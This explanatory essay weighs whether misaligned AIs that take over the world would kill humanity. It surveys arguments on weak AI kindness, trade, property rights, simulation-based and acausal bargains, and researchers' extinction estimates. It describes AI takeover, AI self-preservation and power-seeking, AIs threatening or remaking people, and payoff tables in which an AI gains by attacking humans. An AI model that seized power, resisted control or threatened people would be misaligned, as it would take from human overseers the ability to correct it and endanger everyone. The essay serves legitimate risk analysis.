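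These are strong examples of how a little caring could lead to a bad future, but they are much weaker as an argument for extinction. In at least four of the seven, people with living bodies remain. Keeping someone alive is easier than giving them a good life, because a life can go badly in many ways without ending. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is little comfort, and that they expect reality to be much stranger than any of their examples.

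The novelty example is also a weaker objection to pseudokindness than to an attempt to copy human values, because an AI that let people have what they wanted would let them have novelty even if it found novelty worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a version of this point. They say developers wouldn't need to list every human value if they could get an AI to care about what humans are trying to do, and that this might be possible in principle. But they think present training methods are far too crude, because the AI would still need the right idea of who counts as human and what those humans are trying to do.

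Christiano would require much less precision, since he was discussing an AI that had failed to learn what its developers wanted but still gave a little weight to people's objections. The two sides therefore disagree about what range of values would be enough, as well as how likely an AI is to end up within it. Some of Greenblatt's readers called respect for the actual preferences of existing beings a very narrow target in the space of possible minds. One argued that if developers had a decent chance of hitting it, they would already have solved 90% of the alignment problem. Greenblatt replied that humans developed this respect without anyone aiming for it, and that training for commercially useful behaviour might be enough to produce a small preference of this kind.

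### Respect without affection

An AI might leave people alone without being fond of them, just as people usually leave their neighbours' property alone whether or not they like the neighbours. Carlsmith describes a group of humans who most like to spend their money on making paperclips. They obey the law, treat others well and keep their boxes of paperclips in their own gardens. Most people would think this a waste, but a liberal society would let them do it. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish to control what others do with what is properly theirs.

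He thinks discussions of AI often conflate the fear that AIs will kill people and take their property with the fear that AIs will use distant galaxies for something worthless. An AI that kept to its own share of the universe might waste those galaxies without killing or robbing anyone. It would only have to treat people's not wanting to die as a reason not to kill them, even if it didn't like them or want the same things.

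This protection can't come from a goal about how matter should ultimately be arranged. Greenblatt pointed out in discussion that an AI with only that kind of goal would have no reason to favour people just because they were using some of the matter first.

Carlsmith was trying to explain human niceness, and he didn't claim that AIs would have it. Yudkowsky thinks it is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures. An AI that has seized power has also already broken one of the most important boundaries, which makes it less likely to respect the others. It still might, just as a burglar may be willing to break into a house but not to kill the people asleep inside.

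An AI would also have to decide where people's boundaries were. It might never touch a human body but see no reason why people should own the sunlight or have any say over its waste heat. To survive, people would need a claim to a habitable planet as well as to their own bodies.

Even people who believe in leaving others alone make exceptions. Carlsmith would let a neighbour make paperclips, but wouldn't let him torture a child behind closed curtains. An AI with similar principles might intervene because of what people do to animals or to other AIs. People could accept being stopped from running factory farms. But if the AI decided that humans could never be trusted with weaker beings, it might confine humans or change them.

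### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, wants developers to aim for much more than a tiny amount of care for humans. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that they should give AIs "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any clever AI to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he doubts that people can stay safe by dominating it. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

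Hinton also suggested that the instinct might last because most AI mothers would not want people to die, and so would not want to remove it. This is the usual argument that an agent has a reason to keep its present goals, except that here those goals would protect people. He was more doubtful by October 2026, when he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that surpass humans and can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

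He also said in 2025 that it was not clear to him how to do this technically, ABC 17 News reported. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the approach. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that a human mother's care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie, which reports his criticism, adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and might stop when its incentives changed.

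Thagard's objection shows that developers can't assume an AI will care for people as a mother does just because it talks like one. But to keep people alive, an AI would need a stable goal of doing so, not a mother's body chemistry, and it's unclear whether anyone can train that goal into it. Hinton doesn't think present systems have such a goal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that their main concern is to achieve "whatever goal you give them" and not human well-being.

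If developers aimed for a mother's devotion and produced only a trace of it, that might still be enough to prevent extinction. But the comparison also illustrates Soares's worry. Because a mother cares about her baby, she makes decisions for it, teaches it her own values and doesn't let it wander off. An AI that cared about humans might treat them the same way, and it might never decide that they were grown up enough to make their own decisions.

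### Preferences that point the wrong way

If training could give an AI a weak preference for keeping people alive, it could also give the AI a weak preference for something that would kill them. Either preference could be enough to determine whether people survive.

One participant in the 2023 discussion asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of a desire to watch its enemies suffer or to exercise power over others. Those desires are human traits too, and an AI could learn them from the same writing as kindness. Another participant pointed out that people may spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals but spend far more on producing meat, cheese and eggs. How an AI would treat people depends on the balance between all of its preferences about them.

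Messy preferences could therefore lead an AI to kill people as well as to keep them alive. In the earlier example, an AI with a hundred independent desires had a 63% chance of at least one that favoured living people. If each desire also has a 0.1% chance of favouring something that would kill them, the AI has about a 10% chance of at least one harmful desire. An AI with both kinds will probably act on the stronger one unless it can find a way to satisfy both.

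The harmful desire needn't involve hatred. One of Greenblatt's readers suggested that an AI might have a weak preference for using the Earth to grow the economy, save the ecosystem, cure cancer or make everything beautiful, and that any of these could kill everyone if the AI took it far enough. An AI that wanted to maximise obedience to the law might prefer a planet without people, since no one could then break the law. Greenblatt answered that the AI would need few resources to keep people alive somewhere else while it did what it liked with the Earth. This would work if the AI only wanted the planet, but not if it wanted to change the people.

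Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely but possible that an AI would actively want to kill people, or to remake them so that they all approve of it. In his notes for Redwood Research, he argues that an AI that thought about such a preference would probably come to want something less specific than control over the people alive now. For example, an AI that likes approval might prefer to build a vast number of new minds that approve of it, and have no particular interest in eight billion humans.

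If reflection turns an AI's wish to control living humans into a wish for some general kind of mind, the AI is less likely to want to harm existing people. But reflection could change a wish to keep them alive in the same way, which makes the AI less likely to want to help them. Greenblatt could reply that kindness is different because it is directed at existing beings from the start, while a wish for approval is not. This is plausible if the AI has learned to respond to what people want, but less so if it has only learned to like having human-like things around.

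Christiano gave a different reason to think spite is unlikely. An evolved animal can sometimes benefit from hurting another even if it also hurts itself, but he couldn't see what an AI would gain from this during training. If an AI learned to make threats, it would probably do so as a means to something else, not because it enjoyed them. His critic suggested that spite might still arise if developers trained AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or if they tried to teach an AI justice and left it with a desire to punish.

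Even an AI without spite might threaten to harm people to get something from another powerful agent that cared about them, and then carry out the threat. Greenblatt says this would probably be worse for the victims than death. He finds it hard to see why anyone would want to do such things to a powerless group of humans, but he doesn't rule it out.

Altogether, he estimates that active motives to kill or remake people add about an 8% chance that many people die after a takeover, and a 4% chance of extinction. These are rough guesses that depend on his view that AIs would rarely hold on to detailed preferences about living humans. Someone who found Soares's argument about altered humans more convincing would give higher figures.

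## Would it gain anything by keeping humans alive?

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive if it got something in return. People could work for it or be part of a legal system it relied on. Aliens or more fortunate civilisations might also be willing to reward the AI for sparing people.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people have much to offer. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on their book's website, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It could rearrange the atoms in people into something more symmetrical, even though human bodies are already fairly symmetrical and people make a lot of symmetrical things, such as wheels. Even if the AI specifically wanted humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using as few resources as possible. Farms treat chickens similarly. Nobody has yet found a more efficient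 way to make eggs, so farms keep hens in whatever conditions produce the most eggs for the money, and breeders have produced meat birds with breasts so large that some can't walk.

The argument is that an AI would find substitutes for people, and that if it didn't, it would treat people badly. This would lead to extinction only if the AI found substitutes.

### Trading with a weaker partner

A country can gain by trading with another that is worse at making everything. Economists call this the law of comparative advantage. MIRI illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

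| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. It spends eight hours making 30 extra buns and trades them to Sylvania for 15 hotdogs, which it would have needed nine hours to make. If the AI is like Freedonia and humanity is like Sylvania, the AI seems to have a reason to keep us alive.

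But Freedonia saves only one hour by trading. If it could save two hours by taking Sylvania's land, it would do better to take the land and lose the trade. The law compares ways of using workers who will exist whatever happens, so it can't show that a worker produces enough to pay for their own food.

Growing food for one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight if crops turn 1% of it into food. Solar panels that turned 20% of the same sunlight into electricity would supply 48 kilowatt-hours a day. That is enough for 48 hours of work by robots that use one kilowatt each, compared with eight hours from the person. An AI that was short of sunlight would therefore lose by feeding the person, even if the robots did the job no better. The AI and the person could still both gain from trade at some wage, but that wage might not buy enough food to live on.

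Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful. They argue that humans could remain worth hiring for much longer than many people expect, even if AIs became better at every task, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on some tasks. This would be true while AIs were scarcer than land and energy. But an AI that can copy itself can have as many workers as it has chips and power to run, and the land that grows people's food could be used to generate some of that power. Soares adds, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

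In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson describes several reasons a superintelligence might limit what it takes from people, even if it gives their welfare no weight. If several AIs compete, people can flee from one that takes too much. A single AI that rules everyone has a reason for restraint too, because it can take more in the long run if people keep producing. People could also threaten to make only what they need to survive, so that an AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance.

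Suppose people produce 100 units a year. The AI can take 40 every year, or take all 100 once and leave everyone to starve. Taking 40 a year yields more by the third year, so a patient AI would let people live. But if it could get 50 units a year by covering their farms with its own machines, it would do better without them from the start. Thompson's models assume that the AI is very strong, but also that human output is still worth having.

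### Work that machines can't yet do

Human labour would be most valuable just after a takeover, when the AI might have too few robots to run its power stations and chip factories. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, expects a long period in which AIs and humans need each other. In *The case for AI property rights*, he notes that AIs learn skills in a different order from people. At the start of 2026, AIs could solve mathematics olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight.

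How long this would protect people depends on how fast the AI could build robots. Suppose robots do 1% of the physical work it needs and people do the rest. If the amount of work stayed the same, robots could do all of it once their number had doubled seven times. That would take seven years if their number doubled every year, or seven months if it doubled every month. An AI that was expanding would have more work to do and might keep people longer, but it would also have a stronger reason to automate.

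Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that people would only slow a superintelligence down. A human and an AI playing chess together do worse than the AI alone, and doctors working with an AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does by itself. To the objection that a variety of viewpoints is always helpful, they reply that an AI could design minds that differed from one another far more than humans do and used less energy.

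These are good reasons to think that a superintelligence wouldn't want human advice, but they don't show that it could do without human labor. An AI that killed its maintenance workers before it could replace them might destroy itself. However, it would need only enough people to do the work and support one another, perhaps far fewer than eight billion. Once robots could do the work, those people would be safe only if the AI had by then acquired some other reason to spare them.

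### Curiosity and history

An AI might want to study people, since humans have the only civilisation known to science, or to preserve the species that created it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI company xAI hopes to give its AI a motive of this kind by making it care about truth and curiosity, on the grounds that humans produce truths and are interesting.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could investigate the world without feeling anything like curiosity, just as a chess program wins without any drive to win. If it liked interesting things, it could probably build minds that interested it more than ours. An AI that cared about history could keep preserved brains, or a digital record of how everyone's atoms were arranged, instead of living people.

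The last point is strong for an AI that can already make such records. Until it can, killing everyone would destroy information it could never recover, and even a slight interest in that information might be enough for it to keep some people alive. But a few thousand people might be a large enough sample, and the AI could treat them like laboratory animals. Once it had scanned their brains, it would no longer have this reason to keep them alive, unless it wanted to see what living people would do next.

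### Would AIs respect human property?

People might be safe even if they weren't useful to AIs, as long as the AIs relied on the same property rights that protected people. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion, not counting federal land and buildings. They could change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing.

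Assadi's historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, although there was also a civil war. He argues that AIs that owned property would want to avoid anything like this, so they would leave human owners alone even if people no longer worked and lived on rents and dividends.

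People might even be safer if they owned very little. Suppose humans hold a thousandth of the world's wealth. If the AIs took it and divided it among themselves, each would become about 0.1% richer. That wouldn't be worth it if taking the wealth raised each AI's risk of later losing everything by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Daniel Filan asked Assadi, on episode 48 of his AI safety podcast AXRP, why the AIs wouldn't agree to rob everyone who produced nothing. Assadi replied that most AIs would expect better ones to make them obsolete too, so they wouldn't want a rule that let others take the property of the useless. Filan suggested that people might be much harder to upgrade than AIs. The AIs could also agree to protect only machines, and then no AI would fear losing its protection. Assadi doubts they would divide the world this way, because different AIs might have closer ties to particular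 humans than to one another.

He accepts that his argument fails if one AI holds all the power or if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly. It is also much weaker if AIs become powerful suddenly, before they depend on human institutions. He puts the chance of the kind of runaway software improvement that could cause this at 5–10%. The worst precedent he discusses is Tasmania in the nineteenth century. British settlers shared no legal system with the Aboriginal Tasmanians, killed many of them in a short war and sent the few survivors to a penal colony, where their numbers dwindled.

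Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They see humans and AIs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace than at war. Suppose an AI gets 50 if both sides keep the peace, 60 if only it attacks, 20 if both attack, and nothing if only the humans attack. Then it should attack. But suppose peace would also bring it another 100 through years of trade. If the humans kept the peace, the AI would get 150 by doing the same and only 60 by attacking. It would still attack if it expected the humans to strike first.

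The bargain is mainly a way to prevent a takeover. If AIs have taken power without a deal they intend to keep, either nobody offered them the bargain or it failed. Assadi's argument could still apply, because conquerors often leave much private property alone. The British didn't confiscate everything in India, for example, and some royal houses there kept their lands until 1948. But keeping their property would not save people if the AIs were free to overheat the planet.

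Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to honour an agreement with people who could no longer punish it. This is convincing for a single AI. If there were many, they could punish one another for stealing from humans, but only if they wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares's usual objection about efficiency applies here too, since AIs might secure their own property just as well by agreeing to protect only each other. Human owners would be safe if the AIs found it difficult or risky to exclude them.

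### Aliens who might buy humans

An AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens strong enough that it had to trade with them. Some of them might pay for humans, out of kindness or for their own purposes. If the AI expected this, it would have a reason to keep something to sell them.

Soares and Yudkowsky call the sale of stored brain scans the most plausible story they know of in which humanity goes on living, though not a happy one. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post asked why aliens were more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many alien civilisations and only one has to be interested.

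The AI could gain by preserving humans even if it was unlikely to find a buyer. If it could store everyone's scans using a trillionth of its resources, and a buyer would give it the equivalent of a millionth in exchange, storing them would be worthwhile if the chance of a sale was better than one in a million. Keeping the Earth habitable might take closer to a billionth, so the chance would have to be better than one in a thousand.

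Aliens might offer more for living people than for scans, but the AI would have to keep humans alive for a very long time. David Matolcsi, whose own proposal involves a different kind of buyer, thinks the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away. Even if it and the AI spread towards each other at almost the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for 50 million years. An AI interested only in the sale would probably keep scans instead.

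### An AI that might be in a simulation

The other possible buyers are civilisations that built a superintelligence and kept control of it. Even if they never met the AI that had taken over our world, they and the AI could engage in *acausal trade*, in which agents who can't communicate still cooperate because each predicts what the other would do.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes how simulations could give an AI a reason to keep humans alive. A successful civilisation spends a small part of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has just become able to take over the world. After a simulated AI takes over, it can earn a reward by leaving people free on Earth and changing its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them.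 It must do both before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or tries to test whether it is in a simulation, they stop it, and the most it can hope to receive is a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over a real world has to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Suppose that out of ten civilisations like ours, two succeed and eight lose control to AIs that want paperclips. Each of the two winners runs 100 simulations, so there are 200 simulated takeovers and eight real ones. By sparing people, the AI loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated:

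expected gain = (200/208) × 10 − (8/208) × 1 ≈ 9.6 planets

So it should spare them, even if it has no interest in people.

Critics in the comments pointed out that the number of simulations doesn't matter here. Each winner could run a single simulation with a reward of 1,000 planets, and the AIs would gain just as much in total. The winners must hand over more planets in total than the other AIs give up by sparing people. In this example, the eight AIs give up eight planets, so each winner has to hand over more than four.

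However, if sparing people delayed the AI's expansion by a month, it would lose much more than a planet: about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could reach. If a fraction q of civilisations succeed, each must then pay a share of its own resources greater than

(1 − q)/q × 1/(60 billion)

| Civilisations that succeed | Share of its resources each must pay |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 15 billion |
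| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 60 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 in 60 billion | All of them |

Matolcsi thinks enough people care about their friends and families to make one part in ten million available for such payments. That would cover a month's delay if at least one civilisation in 6,000 succeeded.

Matolcsi would base the reward on what the AI did. He would give it ten planets if it left people alone, fewer if it had killed some of them, and two if it kept only a small free population or ran everyone as uploads. An AI that wanted only to survive might accept much worse terms, because it has little use for a whole universe. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, and would give it an even chance of surviving if it only left people alone on Earth.

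### Are there enough survivors to pay?

Soares argued in 2022 that clever decision theory would not persuade an AI to spare people. His objection to Matolcsi's version of the idea is that successful civilisations may be far too rare. He relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps splitting into branches where different things happen. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival need not think that it survives in 20% of the branches. If a coin has landed under a cup, you may think heads is 50% likely, but the coin shows the same side in almost every branch that has split off since it landed.

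Similarly, the difficulty of alignment and how sensibly people behave may already have settled whether we succeed or fail. If surviving would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses from here, humanity would survive in only about one branch in 4 × 10²². Even by trading away everything they had, the survivors could barely get a single star for the rest.

Matolcsi replies that the payers could come from a history that diverged from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to ours to have the same idea. Another participant argues that even recent branches must differ by much more than Soares suggested, because small quantum events decades ago helped determine who was born. If Soares's own work lowers the chance of catastrophe by even one in ten billion, those events changed humanity's chances by far more than 75 coin tosses' worth of luck would allow.

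Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would probably be enough if they could have begun 50 years ago. But he thought that more distant survivors would have many more doomed worlds to rescue, and might care less about ours. Matolcsi answered that there would also be more survivors to share the work, so only the ratio of survivors to doomed worlds matters.

Soares also thought that survivors would waste most of their resources simulating the wrong civilisations, because they couldn't know which of the countless imaginable ones had really existed and failed. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he conceded that this was a mistake. An AI that can't tell a real world from a simulated one gains by accepting the offer, provided that the simulated AIs want the same kinds of things as the real ones. Soares had similarly objected that the survivors wouldn't know whether to reward an AI with paperclips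 or gold obelisks, but in Matolcsi's scheme they can ask the AI they are simulating.

Even so, Soares thinks the simulations are an unnecessary complication. Aliens could openly buy the creators from the AI for one star and give them another to live on, instead of secretly testing the AI and giving it two stars for letting its creators live on one. He concedes that some aliens might buy them as part of a bargain among civilisations to rescue one another, but expects others to act on whims. He therefore expects that if people did get a future, it would be strange rather than pleasant.

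### Would they want to pay?

The survivors might have better uses for their resources. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can enjoy more together than apart. Matolcsi finds this baffling. Many people think saving the Earth in another world is obviously worth a few distant planets, and they could give up planets from their own share even if everyone else refused. He also complains that Soares warns people that AI will probably kill their children but won't support a promise that could make this less likely.

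But Matolcsi can't force his future self to keep his promise. One critic compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. The critic doubted that people in the far future would feel they owed their former selves anything. But a chance of payment may be enough for the AI. If there is only a 50% chance that the promise will be kept, the people making it can compensate by promising twice as much.

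The AI could try to undermine the offer by running its own simulations, in which it rewards younger versions of itself for ignoring human wishes. Matolcsi thinks the AI would have trouble offering more than humans would. An AI that values every planet equally would gain nothing by giving up more than one planet to keep one, whereas some people would gladly give up ten to save the Earth.

He considers other failures more likely. The AI might want something so cruel that no decent civilisation would give it any planets, or it might dismiss the idea and take Earth. The offer of ten planets also would not stop an AI from killing people during the takeover if killing them made it even slightly more likely to gain control of the universe.

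### How much depends on the AI's decision theory?

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news, even if that action doesn't cause the good outcome. *Updateless decision theory* recommends following the plan that would have seemed best before the agent learned which situation it was in.

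| Reason to spare people | Would it persuade an AI that follows causal decision theory? |
|---|---|
| Aliens may buy humans later | Yes |
| The AI may be in a simulation | Yes, while it thinks this is likely enough |
| Successful civilisations pay in other worlds, but the AI knows that its own world is real | No |
| Other agents who reason like the AI may make the same choice | No |

A causal AI would have no reason to spare people once it discovered that its world was real, so Matolcsi wants it to change its own code before it finds out. An updateless AI might keep the bargain even after learning this, because a policy of sparing people would bring it more paperclips across all the worlds. Several commenters expect a superintelligence to reason this way. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over might not, which is partly why he wants to run many simulations. An AI that ignored a tiny chance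 of a huge reward might still take notice if it was probably in a simulation.

Decision theory also matters for the survivors, who can't cause anything to happen in the worlds that failed. If they care only about the effects of their actions, they have no reason to give anything up for those worlds. To do so, they would have to follow another decision theory, feel bound by their promise, or want to reward the AI for its own sake.

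Soares also objects that some schemes of this kind are threats, and that a sensible AI ignores threats because giving in would invite more of them. That objection would be a serious problem for a plan to punish simulated AIs, but Matolcsi offers rewards instead. He wants even an AI that turns down the offer to be glad it existed. However, an AI that cared mostly about its own survival might not see much difference between losing a reward and being threatened with shutdown.

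### Cooperation without payment

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which requires neither simulations nor buyers. If the universe is large enough, it may contain huge numbers of agents who reason much as the AI does. The AI can't influence them, but its own choice is evidence of what they will choose. If it puts resources into a good that many of them value, it should expect many of them to do the same.

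Suppose the AI values each unit spent on its own project 1,000 times as much as a unit spent on this shared good. A million agents make the same choice as it does. All of them value the shared good, but only 100 value its project. If the AI spends one unit on its project, it can expect 100 units in total to go towards it. If it spends that unit on the shared good, it can expect a million units to go towards that. It values those million units as much as 1,000 units spent on its project, which is ten times what it would get by choosing the project.

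Christiano thinks this kind of reasoning could be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares said the idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. It would not sway an AI that follows causal decision theory, because the AI's choice has no effect on what the other agents do.

People would also need to be part of what the other agents valued. If most of them wanted happiness in general, the AI might use the Earth's resources to build happier minds instead of keeping humans alive. And if the AI itself placed no value on the shared good, it would gain nothing from there being more of it. It would then spare people only if it expected agents elsewhere to make paperclips for it in return, and they could do that only if they guessed that some distant AI wanted paperclips.

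## What probabilities do researchers give, and why do they differ?

Some researchers estimate how likely it is that everyone would die if misaligned AIs had already taken over. Others estimate how likely AI is to kill everyone at all, which also depends on whether a takeover happens. If AI could cause extinction only by taking over, then

P(extinction from AI) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

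Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance of a takeover, and that it would certainly kill everyone. Another thinks there is a 40% chance of a takeover, and a one-in-four chance that it would kill everyone. Both would put the overall chance of extinction at 10%, though they disagree sharply about what would follow a takeover. People who give very high overall estimates have less room to disagree in this way, because anyone whose estimate is above 90% must think that the chance of a takeover and the chance that it would kill everyone are both above 90%.

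### Greenblatt's calculation

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction if AI takes over, and expects about half of humanity to die on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows his working, so readers can see which of his guesses matter most.

He begins with industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone gave it a reason to. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or racing a rival. That leaves

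0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

as the chance that a small motive exists and works. But there is also perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, one for which the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. Greenblatt therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. The AI might also not want to expand quickly. After allowing for this, he is left with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

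He then adds the deaths from two other causes.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Deaths on a large scale, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% | 25% of people on average |

If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is

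1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of humanity that dies is then 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51%.

### What happens if the inputs change?

Greenblatt's 15% chance of extinction from industry equals his chance that the AI has no motive to spare people. That makes sense, because he thinks an AI with all the power and no such motive would kill everyone. If the two numbers always match, and m is the chance that the AI has at least a small motive, then

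P(extinction given takeover) ≈ 1 − (m × 0.96 × 0.95)

The table shows what this formula gives for different inputs. It keeps Greenblatt's assumption that 35% of people die when humanity survives.

| Input | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figures (m = 85%) | 22% | 50% |
| m = 95% | 13% | 44% |
| m = 50% | 54% | 70% |
| m = 35% | 68% | 79% |
| m = 12.5% | 89% | 93% |
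| m = 85%, but the takeover itself has a 30% chance of killing everyone | 43% | 63% |

Each percentage point taken off m, the chance that the AI has any of the motives Greenblatt describes, adds about 0.9 points to the chance of extinction. Someone can therefore accept the rest of his reasoning and still arrive at almost 90%. One of his readers would, having put m at no more than 10–15%: about 1% for caring learned in training, 1% for deals with humans in other worlds, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. The reader thought that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, there would probably have been no takeover.

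The outcome is harder to predict if a small motive is less likely to be enough. Greenblatt's figures imply that some people usually survive even when the motive fails. If that remained true, raising the chance of failure from 15% to 50% would cause many more deaths but not much more extinction. If everyone died whenever the motive failed, the chance of extinction would instead be 61%.

Greenblatt later raised two of his estimates in the discussion under the Redwood Research notes. He put the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at about 35%, and the chance that it causes something like extinction at about 25%. With his other figures unchanged, the total chance of extinction would be about 32%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty over what counts as extinction.

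He also gave separate figures for the two kinds of motive. He put the chance that an AI would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive at 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it a reason to do so at 75%, provided that the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and the AI always met those conditions, the chance of at least one motive would be

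1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 84%

This is almost exactly the 85% he started with, but it relies heavily on trade. If the conditions held only half the time, the chance of a motive would fall to 59%, and the chance of extinction would rise to 46%. Without trade, the chance of extinction would be 68%. Greenblatt also accepts that the two motives are correlated. If humans, after thinking about it, would not care about rescuing other humans who wanted to stay physically alive, caring AIs and generous trading partners would both be less likely. The chance of at least one motive is therefore probably below 84%.

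### Other estimates that assume a takeover

Several other people have given figures that assume a takeover, though they did not all estimate the same thing.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Everyone dies | 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Average share of people who die | 50% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions die | About 50% |
| Another participant in the 2023 discussion | More than 99% of people die | 50%, later 20% |
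| A reader of Greenblatt's notes, 2026 | Average share of people who die | 89% |

Christiano's estimate, from a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, is also 50%, but it could mean far fewer deaths than Greenblatt's. If two billion of eight billion people died in half of all takeovers and nobody died in the rest, the average share of people killed would be 12.5%.

The other participant in that discussion at first gave a 50% chance that more than 99% of people would die, and thought everyone would die in two thirds of those cases. That makes the chance of extinction about 33%. When someone asked why the 50% was so high, the participant lowered it to about a third, and later to 20%, though no new evidence had appeared.

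In the comments on his post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares said he wasn't sure he would go above 90% on his guess that people would end up dead rather than altered beyond recognition. He had not really tried to work out how confident he was. That guess covers only one part of the question, and he has not given a figure for the whole.

The estimate of 89% comes from a reader who thinks a takeover would kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The reader expects that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. The reader compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

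This reader began with the chances of different death tolls from superintelligence. There was a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. To get 89%, one has to assume that takeovers make up the first two groups and none of the third:

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

But an AI could take over without killing many people. If a third of the cases in the last group were bloodless takeovers, the average share of people who died in a takeover would fall to 57%. The reader's estimate would then be close to Greenblatt's, with the three original probabilities unchanged.

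### Overall figures

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he spoke after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was talking about a future without proper safeguards.

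Hubinger's figure includes the chance that AI gets into a position to kill everyone, so it isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25%. If both were right, and extinction required a takeover, the chance of a takeover within ten years would have to be at least 40%. If a takeover had a 90% chance of killing everyone, an 11% chance of a takeover would be enough to match Hubinger's figure.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that Christiano put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He also put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at 50%, so the combined chance of a takeover that kills billions is 11%.

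In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median was 10% for a question about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI. The second figure is higher even though that question covers only one cause of disaster, so the wording affects the answers. The second question also combines extinction with outcomes in which people survive but lose power.

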